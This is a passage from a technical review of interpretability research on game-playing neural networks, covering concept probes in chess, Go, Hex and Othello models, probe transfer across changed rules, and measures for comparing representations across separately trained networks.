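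Lovering and colleagues scored each probe by its selectivity, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of a second probe fitted on boards with the cells shuffled. Selectivity was high for the short-term concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. This was also true of networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why short-term concepts are detected best in the final layers. These concepts depend on chains across the whole board, which may take more layers to compute, and they bear directly on the next move, which the network chooses just after the final layer.

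A network can encode a concept without using it, so the researchers also built behavioural tests. To test the bridge, they linked both players' stones to the edges so that the opponent could win by breaking through. When the opponent enters one of the two empty cells, the agent must take the other or lose. They made 100 boards like this for each of the seven useful patterns, and by the end of training the agent could use all seven to win. However, the agent could also pass each test by blocking the opponent's nearly finished chain, so a pass does not prove that it recognised the particular pattern.

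The agent did worse with dead and captured cells, which it should leave empty. At the end of training, it still played a useless move in 25% of these tests. AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so it does little to discourage wasted moves in a won position. In one such position, the agent used more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. A concept can be correct and useful to people but matter little to an agent trained this way.

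Lovering and colleagues found that the agent, playing with search, began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy began to rise. The search can find the right reply to a broken bridge by trying out continuations, even when the policy output doesn't favour it. As the policy output learns to match the search, the network gradually comes to encode the pattern. This order is consistent with search finding the concepts first, but the researchers did not change either component to test whether one caused the other. The network did not learn which cells are neighbours any earlier than it learned the patterns.

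### Go concepts from players' comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took most of their labels from written comments on Go games. They collected 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments, from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service in which stronger players reviewed weaker players' games. They labelled each position by which of 30 common Go terms appeared in its comment. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly from the board.

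They probed two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program that learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's. They evaluated the probes by ROC AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The four board patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, while the 30 terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 and 0.73. Atari is easy to detect on a Go board, so its low scores reflect the labels more than the networks. Reviewers often don't mention an obvious atari, and sometimes mention threats that never arise in the game.

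Comments can also make a probe seem to have found a concept when it hasn't. Tomlin and colleagues included 60 ordinary words as a control, and probes predicted one of them, "opponents", with scores of 0.85 and 0.89, far better than they predicted "atari". The researchers suggest that the word is correlated with certain Go concepts. A probe for a Go term could likewise succeed by picking up something else that tends to be on the board when reviewers use the term.

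The board patterns were easiest to read from early layers, and the terms from middle to late layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that later layers encode more abstract ideas, such as those players put into words. Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. This agreement is notable because the networks differed in training, architecture and input format, but it shows only that the same words were easy or hard to predict from both. A vague word like "up" would be hard to predict from any Go network.

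### Accuracy and importance in Stockfish

Stockfish has used a small neural network since version 12, and for some time it also kept the hand-written evaluation functions that the network had largely replaced. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) used the outputs of these functions as labels for probing the network. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), which reprints the study, reports that the probes predicted material best, and threats and king safety worst. A weighted sum of the hand-written functions accounted for about half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

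Threats therefore scored poorly in two very different chess networks, but both were tested against Stockfish's definition of threats. The Stockfish network correctly rated positions in which a knight was about to attack two pieces at once, although the hand-written functions did not detect the threat. The low scores may reflect a limitation of Stockfish's definition rather than a failure of the networks to represent threats.

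In a second study, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) asked whether a concept that a probe reads accurately is also important to the network's play. For each of six concepts, such as "only one player has a pair of bishops", they trained a new version of the network on data without any positions containing that concept. They then had each version play 9,000 games against the normal network to measure how much playing strength it had lost, in Elo points.

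Hiding positions in which only one side had a queen weakened the network most, by 31.6 Elo points, equivalent to scoring 45.5% of the points against the normal network. Hiding the bishop pair weakened it by 21.7 Elo points, the rook pair by 11.7, the knight pair by 10.0 and opposite-coloured bishops by 6.7. The sixth concept, exactly five pawns on dark squares, was invented to be irrelevant, and hiding it made no clear difference.

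The correlation between these losses and the accuracy of a linear probe on the normal network was 0.69, or 0.73 when the probe was a small neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson call this relationship moderate and warn against ranking concepts by probe accuracy. For example, probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as many Elo points. The correlation is also uncertain because it rests on only six concepts, and six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one this strong about one time in ten.

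The correlation with importance rose to 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural one when the measure was the probe's accuracy on the normal network minus its accuracy on the network that had never seen the concept. If a concept is just as easy to read from a network that never saw an example of it, high accuracy is weak evidence of what the normal network learned to use. The method requires a new network for every concept, which would take a lot of computation for a large system such as AlphaZero.

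A linear probe can also score poorly on a tightly compressed layer that still contains the information. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce a chess position from 768 numbers to 32. It learned to reconstruct positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers had to contain nearly everything about the board. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became less accurate at detecting from those numbers whether White still had a queen. A neural probe's accuracy rose as the autoencoder improved.

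### Probing work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies examine transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies three probing methods to chess transformers. Accuracy on human concepts reached 85% in early layers but fell in deeper ones, which the paper interprets as a drift towards alien representations. The drop resembles the one for threats and material in AlphaZero, and there are simpler explanations. The deeper layers may no longer use the concept, or may encode it in a form the probe cannot detect.

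In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) more cleanly separated what a network encodes from what it uses. They studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human players' moves, including their mistakes. It takes the players' ratings as an input, so the researchers could change the skill setting while keeping the position and weights fixed. They selected more than a million positions in which the network blundered at the lowest setting and found the best move at higher ones.

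Researchers fitted sparse probes for 172 yes/no concepts, including threats to individual pieces, at each of 11 skill settings. Average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed across settings, and probes fitted at one setting also worked at the others. But the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. This suggests that the network can encode a threat equally well at low and high skill settings but respond to it only at high ones. The way the researchers chose the positions partly explains the size of the rise, but it doesn't explain the flat probe scores.

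Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. The share of best moves at the lowest setting rose to 82.8%. When they trained this layer only on activations from the highest setting, the share still reached 80.0%. The activations at the lowest setting therefore contained the information needed for a good move, but the original output layer did not use it. This makes it risky to infer what an agent will do from what a probe can read.

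Other researchers have begun using probes to change a network as well as read it. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) uses them to edit the internal state of a transformer trained on sequences of chess moves.

### Patterns that recur and scores that cannot be compared

The main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

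| Study | Network | Labels | Score | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero for chess, 20 layers | Stockfish 8 functions and 116 others, on human games | r² or rescaled accuracy | Above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from layer 10 |
| Lovering and colleagues | AlphaZero-style for Hex, 8 layers | Nine patterns, on generated boards | Accuracy minus accuracy on shuffled boards | Short-term concepts peak in final layers, long-term in middle layers |
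| Tomlin and colleagues | Imitation network and ELF OpenGo for Go | 30 terms from comments and four board patterns, on human games | ROC AUC | 0.96 and 0.98 for patterns, 0.68 and 0.70 for terms |
| Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023 | Stockfish's network for chess | Stockfish's hand-written functions | r² | Material highest, threats and king safety lowest |
| Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024 | Stockfish's network, retrained without each concept | Six combinations of pieces, on online human games | Accuracy | Correlation of about 0.7 with importance |
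| Jiao and colleagues | Maia-2 for chess, two transformer blocks | 172 yes/no concepts | Accuracy | About 96% at every skill setting |

In each AlphaZero-style study, many concepts became readable during a single stretch of training. This stretch began about 3% of the way through training in chess and about halfway through in Hex, but the percentages are not comparable because each depends on how long the researchers chose to train. The chess network learned material before king safety, whereas Lovering and colleagues found no obvious order in Hex. It is unknown whether search was also ahead of the network in chess, because McGrath and colleagues did not run the same kind of behavioural tests.

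The depth at which concepts are easiest to read offers a closer parallel. Lovering and colleagues compared their Hex results with the chess plots and noted that check, a short-term concept, was easier to read in higher layers, while material imbalance, which they class as long-term, was easier to read in lower ones. They made this comparison informally, after seeing both sets of results. The Go concepts are harder to compare because Tomlin and colleagues sorted them by whether a simple rule could detect them, and a wall of stones is neither short-term nor long-term. Layer numbers don't correspond across networks either, because a Hex network of this kind can combine distant cells in its first layer, while AlphaZero's chess network needs several layers to combine distant squares.

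The scores cannot be ranked against each other because they use different metrics and different kinds of label. An ROC AUC of 0.73 for "atari" and an accuracy of 96% for chess concepts do not show that a chess network represents threats better than a Go network does.

### "Threat" in two separate networks

All three early studies include something a player would call a threat: the possible capture of a queen in chess, a bridge one stone from winning in Hex, and atari in Go. Probes can decode each of these to some degree, so "threat" passes the weakest test for a shared concept, which is that a separate probe works in each game.

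None of these studies compared how networks for different games encode a concept. The chess probe has 16,384 weights and the Hex probe 512, so their directions cannot be compared directly. The behavioural tests in Hex show that the agent can respond to a threat, but no study changed the representation of a threat inside the networks for two games and compared the effects on play. Each study also fitted and tested its probes on the same game, with no game held out.

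The success of threat probes in both games is unsurprising, since a network that overlooked threats would play either game badly. Probes could detect threats accurately in two strong networks even if the networks computed threats in unrelated ways.

The closest match in these studies is between "mate threat" in chess and the short-term bridge in Hex, since both concern a win that is one move away. Probes also detect both most easily late in the network. The architectures alone could explain this second similarity, because in each one the policy output comes directly after the last shared layers, so the information that determines the next move has to be available there.

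## Testing a concept detector under changed rules

In the chess, Go and Hex studies, each probe was tested only on the game it was trained on. A more demanding test is to train a probe under one set of rules and then apply it, without retraining, to positions from a game with different rules. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with Othello, using probes that detect what is on each square of the board. One small study did it with chess, using probes for strategic concepts.

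### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives only a list of moves and predicts the next one. Each move is a token, one item in a fixed vocabulary, and the input doesn't indicate that D3 and D4 are neighbours or that there is a board. Because the games are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

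The trained network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network whose training games never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still ranked an illegal move first only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to detect whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than linear probes on an untrained network. Small non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

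In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for "black" has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher has described the concept in the wrong terms, which is more likely in an unfamiliar game.

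To check that the network uses this code, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer, so that one disc appeared to change owner. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The network averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game can reach. Yuan and Søgaard later found very similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

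### One game in several vocabularies

*mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) keeps the rules of Othello and changes the vocabulary. A move to A1 is one token in the first "language" and a different token in the second. In some languages a move takes up to three tokens, and in others its column and row are separate tokens. Each training game is in a single language, and the network has to continue the game in that language.

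Hua and colleagues fitted a non-linear probe on games in one language and applied it to games in another. The probe identified about 96% of squares in its own language but only 53% in the other, roughly what it would get by calling every square empty. When the two languages shared a single token, which the researchers call an anchor token, the figure rose to 82%, and with two anchor tokens it reached 97%. Four were enough for the more complicated languages as well.

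Interventions followed the same pattern. Editing the board with the other language's probe left 2.75 errors when the languages were not aligned, no better than the 2.68 Li and colleagues measured without any edit. When the languages were aligned, it left 0.20 errors, compared with 0.19 for the language's own probe.

In some tests, the carried-over probe mistook black for white, or white for black, on nearly every disc. Hua and colleagues gave it credit for the swapped board, which contains the same information. That is reasonable for testing whether two languages share a layout, but anyone using the probe as a detector, without knowing the right answers, would have misread almost every disc.

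Aligned representations also did not make learning carry over from one language to another. Hua and colleagues first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, then trained them further on unrestricted games in one language. With eight anchor tokens, the board representations matched across languages, but predictions in the other language got worse. Those predictions improved only when the network had learned to use one common output vocabulary for every input language.

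### Othello with altered rules

A new vocabulary changes how a game is written down but not what is true on the board. Chawla and colleagues changed the rules as well. In their framework, MetaOthello, a game consists of a starting position, a rule that lists the legal moves and a rule that updates the board after a move. They paired ordinary Othello with three other games:

- NoMidFlip has the same start and the same rule for legal moves, but only the two end discs of a trapped line change colour.
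- DelFlank has a more spread-out start. A player may place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs leave the board.
- Iago has exactly the rules of Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square.

The networks have the same size as Othello-GPT, with eight layers and 512 activations per move in each layer. Each mixed network learned from 40 million random games, half from each game in the pair, and nothing in the input named the game. To score them, the researchers used

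α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the ideal set of move probabilities, Q is the network's, U gives every conceivable move the same probability, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect network scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. All the networks scored above 0.98. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also worked in every game, which gives 64 × 3 = 192 directions per game and layer.

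### Rotating one set of directions onto another

Chawla and colleagues first took the cosine between matching directions, such as "C3 is mine" in Othello and "C3 is mine" in DelFlank. They then repeated the comparison after Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto another. Write the Othello directions as the rows of a table A and the variant's as the rows of a table B, each with 192 rows and 512 columns. The method looks for the matrix R that makes

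‖AR − B‖²

as small as possible, subject to RᵀR = I. The expression adds up the squared gaps between each rotated Othello direction and its partner. The condition on R allows turns and mirror images but no stretching. There is an exact solution. A standard decomposition (the singular value decomposition) writes BᵀA as USVᵀ, and the best R is VUᵀ.

Suppose a toy network has two activations, and the Othello directions for two squares are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the variant's directions are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), both raw cosines are 0, but a quarter turn matches both pairs exactly. If the variant's directions are (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), they are 37 degrees apart, not 90, so no rotation or reflection can match both pairs exactly. The best one gives each pair a cosine of 0.89.

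A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles, more than the 98,304 numbers in each table of directions, so even random directions line up fairly well after alignment. Chawla and colleagues obtained this baseline by shuffling the probe weights:

| Game paired with Othello | Cosine before rotation | Cosine after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
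| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The right baseline for DelFlank's 0.67 is the unrotated 0.03, not 0.68, so the result is well above chance. The network represents Othello and NoMidFlip boards along almost the same directions, and DelFlank boards along related ones. The raw directions for Iago are as unrelated as random ones, but a single rotation per layer aligns them almost exactly.

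The Iago result also casts doubt on a claim in mOthello. Hua and colleagues inferred from their probes' failure to transfer that networks without anchor tokens do not learn a common representation. But the networks may have learned matching representations in rotated coordinates, which a transferred probe would miss.

Chawla and colleagues scored each of these rotations on the same directions they had used to fit it. For Iago, they also ran a stricter test, fitting one rotation for all layers to paired activations from the two games. They then fed the network new Othello games and rotated its activations partway through its layers. The remaining layers predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whereas without the rotation α was −2.9. The rotation worked at every layer except the last, where its effect weakened as the games got longer.

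The 192 directions are not independent evidence, because in Othello-GPT they are built from a smaller set of parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, where one vector for each square and one for each kind of content, combined by a common rule, recover the board with 99% accuracy. All the MetaOthello games have the same grid and the same three possible contents for each square, so part of the agreement may come from the grid. Lee and colleagues also subtract the average from probe weights before taking cosines, because adding the same vector to all three directions for a square changes the cosines without changing the probe's answer.

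### Editing one game with another game's probe

In a cross-probe intervention, the researcher uses a probe fitted on one game to change the board that the network represents in another. For example, Chawla and colleagues fed a mixed network a DelFlank game and added the Othello direction for "C3 is mine" at all eight layers. They counted errors against the moves that DelFlank's rules allow on the altered board. The Othello probe worked almost as well as the DelFlank probe.

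This result could occur even if the two games' codes differ. Pushing the activations along a direction whose cosine with the correct one is 0.67 still moves them about two thirds as far along the correct direction, and a strong push may be enough. Chawla and colleagues note that pushing at every layer may make the intervention too strong and that they did not fully tune its strength.

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained separate networks of the same design on Othello and three simpler variants. The first variant lets players place a disc next to any of their own, the second removes flipping, and the third makes both changes. Probes decoded the board well in every network, but each simplification made it harder to change the predicted moves by editing along the probe's directions.

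When discs never flip and the placement rule is unchanged, every game fills in the same checkerboard, so a disc's colour depends only on its square and the network does not need to track it. The drop under the adjacency rule is harder to explain, because discs still flip and the legal moves still depend on the whole board. Cross-probe editing worked in DelFlank, even though it has a similar adjacency rule. This may be because the mixed network had also learned Othello, which requires an editable board representation, and reused that representation for DelFlank.

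### Move sequences that fit two games

If the network encodes the board the same way in two games, it needs some other way to distinguish their rules. This is hardest when a sequence of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards. Suppose White traps three black discs in a row. In Othello all three turn white, while in NoMidFlip the middle one stays black. The boards now differ in one square, which may also change which moves are legal next.

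The best prediction for such an ambiguous sequence s is a weighted mixture. For a move x that is legal in both games, it is

P(x) = P(Othello | s) / n₁ + P(NoMidFlip | s) / n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of legal moves in each game. If both games are equally likely and allow ten and eight moves, x should get 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125. A move that is legal only in Othello should get 0.05. To predict well, the network has to keep track of both boards and of how likely each game is.

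Chawla and colleagues found both kinds of information. The directions for a square differ between the two games in proportion to how often the square's state differs between them. Directions for "empty" are nearly identical, since a disc never leaves the board in either game. Probes for the identity of the game did no better in layers 1 to 4 than a baseline given only the raw list of moves, but were about 90% accurate from layer 5 on. Adding a "NoMidFlip rather than Othello" direction at layer 5 shifted the network's predictions towards NoMidFlip moves, with almost no change in the board state decoded by the probes. Adding it at other layers had little effect.

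They traced this signal to a few components. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network, which then processes the activations at each move separately. The feed-forward network in layer 4 responds to squares where the two games disagree and hardly at all to other squares. One attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on, and the feed-forward network in layer 5 uses it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that the first five layers of ordinary Othello-GPT build up the board and the next two work out the legal moves. The signal for the game therefore arrives just before it is needed to work out the legal moves.

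To test the circuit, Chawla and colleagues steered it on ambiguous sequences that they had not used to find the directions. They measured the probability given to moves that are legal in only one of the games. Othello's share of this probability was 0.48 before steering, and steering raised it to 0.68 or lowered it to 0.01. Steering a different head in the same layer had no effect. Disabling the circuit made moves that were legal only in the wrong game about a hundred times as likely. That failure would barely affect ordinary accuracy figures, since legal moves still received 96.4% of the probability, down from 99.9%.

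Othello and DelFlank diverge much faster. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 would still be legal in Othello after five moves, and about 19 after ten. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 read only 67% of squares correctly, while the Othello probe read 99%. The network was treating the sequences as Othello and no longer represented the DelFlank board accurately. Steering it towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, but steering at layer 5 had no effect on the network's moves. The same probe is highly accurate on typical DelFlank games, so high accuracy on typical positions does not guarantee that a detector will work on the rare ones where the moves so far are legal under two sets of rules.

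### What random play leaves out

MetaOthello provides the clearest evidence that one network can use the same directions under different rules. However, these shared directions represent which discs are where. The networks learned to predict random legal moves, which does not require distinguishing strong moves from weak ones, and the experiments do not test strategic ideas such as threats or sacrifices. All the games use an 8×8 board and closely related rules. Chawla and colleagues trained each network once, on only two games in equal proportions.

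Legality would be a slightly more abstract concept to transfer between games, because every game has legal moves but defines them differently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) fitted linear probes to Othello-GPT, using only standard Othello. The probes separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three violations: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and moving out of turn. In DelFlank a move that traps no discs is often legal, so applying these probes there would show whether the network has a general direction for "illegal" or only directions for particular violations.

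Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games instead of random ones. The move it ranked highest was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even non-linear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games does not treat the same board as the same state when different moves led to it. These weaknesses probably come partly from having far fewer games to train on, but training on skilled play may also produce a less orderly internal representation of the board than training on random play.

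### From chess to Chess960

The Chess960 test in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* is the closest thing to a strategic version of this experiment. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the starting row, so standard opening theory no longer applies, but ideas such as controlling the centre still do. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the network being tested. It has 270 million weights, learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves in positions from 10 million human games, and plays blitz chess at grandmaster level without search.

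The six concepts are open files and diagonals, knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where pawns support a knight), control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the queenside, and pawn advances on the kingside. For standard chess, the labels come from an existing collection of 1,500 test positions sorted by strategic theme. For Chess960, experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept. The researchers fitted three kinds of probe on standard positions and tested them on both sets.

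In the study's table, accuracy fell by 1.45 to 11.68 percentage points across six concepts and three kinds of probe, with an average of 7.6. Only four of the 18 drops exceeded 10 points, although the study's text gives a range of 10–20%. The drops don't match that range as percentages of the original accuracy either, since they then run from 2% to 15%. They are larger relative to guessing, which would presumably score about 50%. The sparse probe for knight outposts, for example, fell from 83.60% to 72.36% and so lost about a third of its margin over guessing.

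The study concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. Memorisation of whole positions is unlikely to be the main reason the probes did worse in Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the boards in their test games also occurred in training, but most of those came from the first few moves. The network could still have learned typical arrangements of pieces. According to *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), chess positions are familiar mainly because of their pawn structures. Pawns start on their usual squares in Chess960, so if the probes relied on familiar structures, one might expect scores for pawn concepts to fall least. Yet the score for pawn play in the centre fell by 9 to 11 points, nearly as much as the score for knight outposts, while the score for control of the centre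 fell by only 1 to 5.

The probe may also score lower on Chess960 because the network plays it less well. The researchers recorded activations for the move the network chose, so a worse move changes the probe's input. The lower score would then mean that the network processes the position poorly as a whole, not that the concept is tied to standard chess.

The small number of positions also makes the size of any one fall very uncertain. With 40 positive examples per concept, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of roughly five to seven points, which is as large as many of the falls. Still, accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three probes, so some real difference between the two sets is likely. In nine of the 18 comparisons, probes fitted on Chess960 positions alone did worse on Chess960 than the probes carried over from standard chess. This could mean that the concepts are harder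 to read in Chess960 positions with any probe, or that 240 positions are too few to fit a good one. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that Chess960 has its own directions for these concepts that the standard probes miss.

The labels may also differ, because different people chose and annotated the two sets, and experts can disagree about what counts as an outpost or as control of the centre. The sets may differ in other ways too, such as the stage of the game. As a control, the same experts could label new positions from standard chess and Chess960 together. If the standard probes also lost seven or eight points on the new standard positions, the change of rules would not explain the drop.

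### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

Chess transformers appear to cope better with unfamiliar positions in tests of behaviour. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's best moves, after removing from the training data every board with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on boards of these kinds and let it choose illegal moves.

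The network chose a legal move on more than 97% of these boards and on 96.45% of Chess960 starting positions. A starting position allows at most 20 of the 1,968 moves that such a network can output, so random choices would be legal about 1% of the time. The most extreme boards had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone black king. On those boards, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice, which suggests that it could still apply the rules but not choose good moves.

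Complete games show a similar gap. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, although 99.36% of its Chess960 moves were legal. On the website Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest this is because human opponents also lose the benefit of familiar openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games.

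In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network made legal moves 95.96% of the time but finished last. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black, though it had never trained for that objective.

These results make it hard to argue that chess transformers only recall familiar positions, but they don't contradict the lower probe scores, because a network can move a knight legally on any board without representing outposts. The weaker tournament results in Chess960 fit the suggestion that poorer play lowered the probe scores, but the link is indirect because the two studies used different networks. The one that Ruoss and colleagues trained is far stronger, with a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players.

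## Comparing the internal representations of separately trained networks

In the MetaOthello experiments, one network played both games, so researchers could apply a direction fitted on one game directly to the other. They can't do this with AlphaZero's separate chess and Go networks because hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes.

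Networks can differ in more than the order of their activations. Suppose a layer computes (4, 2) and the output adds the two numbers to get 6. Another network could compute (8, 2), halve the first number before adding, and still get 6. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule for a network whose output is a weighted sum Wh of its last activations h. For any invertible matrix V, a network with activations Vh and weights WV⁻¹ computes exactly the same outputs. Two networks can therefore play identically even if one's activations are stretched as well as rotated relative to the other's.

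Most methods avoid this problem by giving both networks the same positions and checking whether positions that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

### Three measures of similarity

The most widely used measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, write it as

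CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table with one row per position and one column per activation in the first network, and Y is the same kind of table for the second. Each row must represent the same position in both tables, but the number of columns can differ. Before computing the score, the researcher subtracts each column's average from its entries. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change if either network's activations are rotated or all multiplied by the same nonzero number.

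Two toy networks process the same four positions. Network A has one activation, which separates positions with a threat from those without. Network B has a second activation, which separates early positions from late ones.

| Position | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, early | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Threat, late | 1 | (1, −1) |
| No threat, early | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| No threat, late | −1 | (−1, −1) |

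YᵀX is (4, 0), so the numerator is 16. XᵀX is 4, and ‖YᵀY‖ is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66), or 0.71. If network B's second activation were three times as large, CKA would drop to 0.11, although a probe could still detect threats perfectly from either network's activations. CKA mostly reflects the largest sources of variation in the activations, so it can be low even when the networks share a concept, if that concept accounts for little of the variation.

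Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) ignores the size of distances. For each position i, the researcher finds the k positions with the most similar activations in each network, N(i) in one and M(i) in the other, and computes

mKNN = average over i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

that is, the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. As You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out, two networks can score 1 even if they disagree about how far apart the neighbours are. In the toy example with k = 1 and the second activation tripled, the nearest neighbour of "threat, early" is "threat, late" in network A but "no threat, early" in network B. The same mismatch occurs for all four positions, so the score is 0. If the second activation were half its original size, the score would be 1.

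Stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. The researcher feeds the output of one network's early layers through a small adapter into another's later layers, trains only the adapter and measures how well the combination performs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi, who found that the early layers of image networks are more interchangeable than the later ones. The adapter has to be simple, because a large one could learn computations that the early layers don't perform. A useful control is to stitch in layers from an untrained network and measure how much the adapter can compensate for the lack of training.

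### A chess position is not a Go position

All of these measures were designed for paired inputs. For example, researchers who compare image and language models give one model a photograph and the other its caption. Chess and Go positions have no such pairing. If a researcher paired 1,000 chess positions with 1,000 Go positions arbitrarily, the score would be at the level expected by chance.

Chance is not zero. Shi and colleagues show that randomly paired inputs give an average CKA of

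√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions over which their activations spread. With 1,000 positions and an effective dimension of 200 in each network, unrelated pairs score about 0.20. For mKNN the chance level is k / (n − 1), or 0.01 with ten neighbours.

According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), comparisons across different kinds of data assume that all the observations come from one hidden source, each through its own process. This is plausible for a photograph and its caption, since both come from the same scene. A game of chess and a game of Go have no such common source, so the researcher has to construct the pairs for comparison.

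The simplest solution is to choose games with identical positions and different goals. Hex and Misère Hex have the same boards and moves but opposite winners, so a researcher can give every position to both networks. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) does something similar outside board games, using CKA to compare a network's layers across tasks in a two-dimensional navigation environment. However, positions that are normal in one game can be unusual in the other, because good Hex players try to connect their sides and good Misère Hex players try not to. The similarity score can also be high because both networks encode the same information about the board, even if the raw input already contains it.

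A researcher can also give the same arrangement of black and white stones to networks trained on different games, such as Go and Hex. This assumes that the arrangement makes sense in both games. A Hex cell can have six neighbours but a Go point has at most four, so stones that form a chain in Hex may be disconnected in Go. Many arrangements would also be unlike anything in one network's training data. In MetaOthello, the DelFlank probe lost much of its accuracy on the rare sequences that were also legal in Othello.

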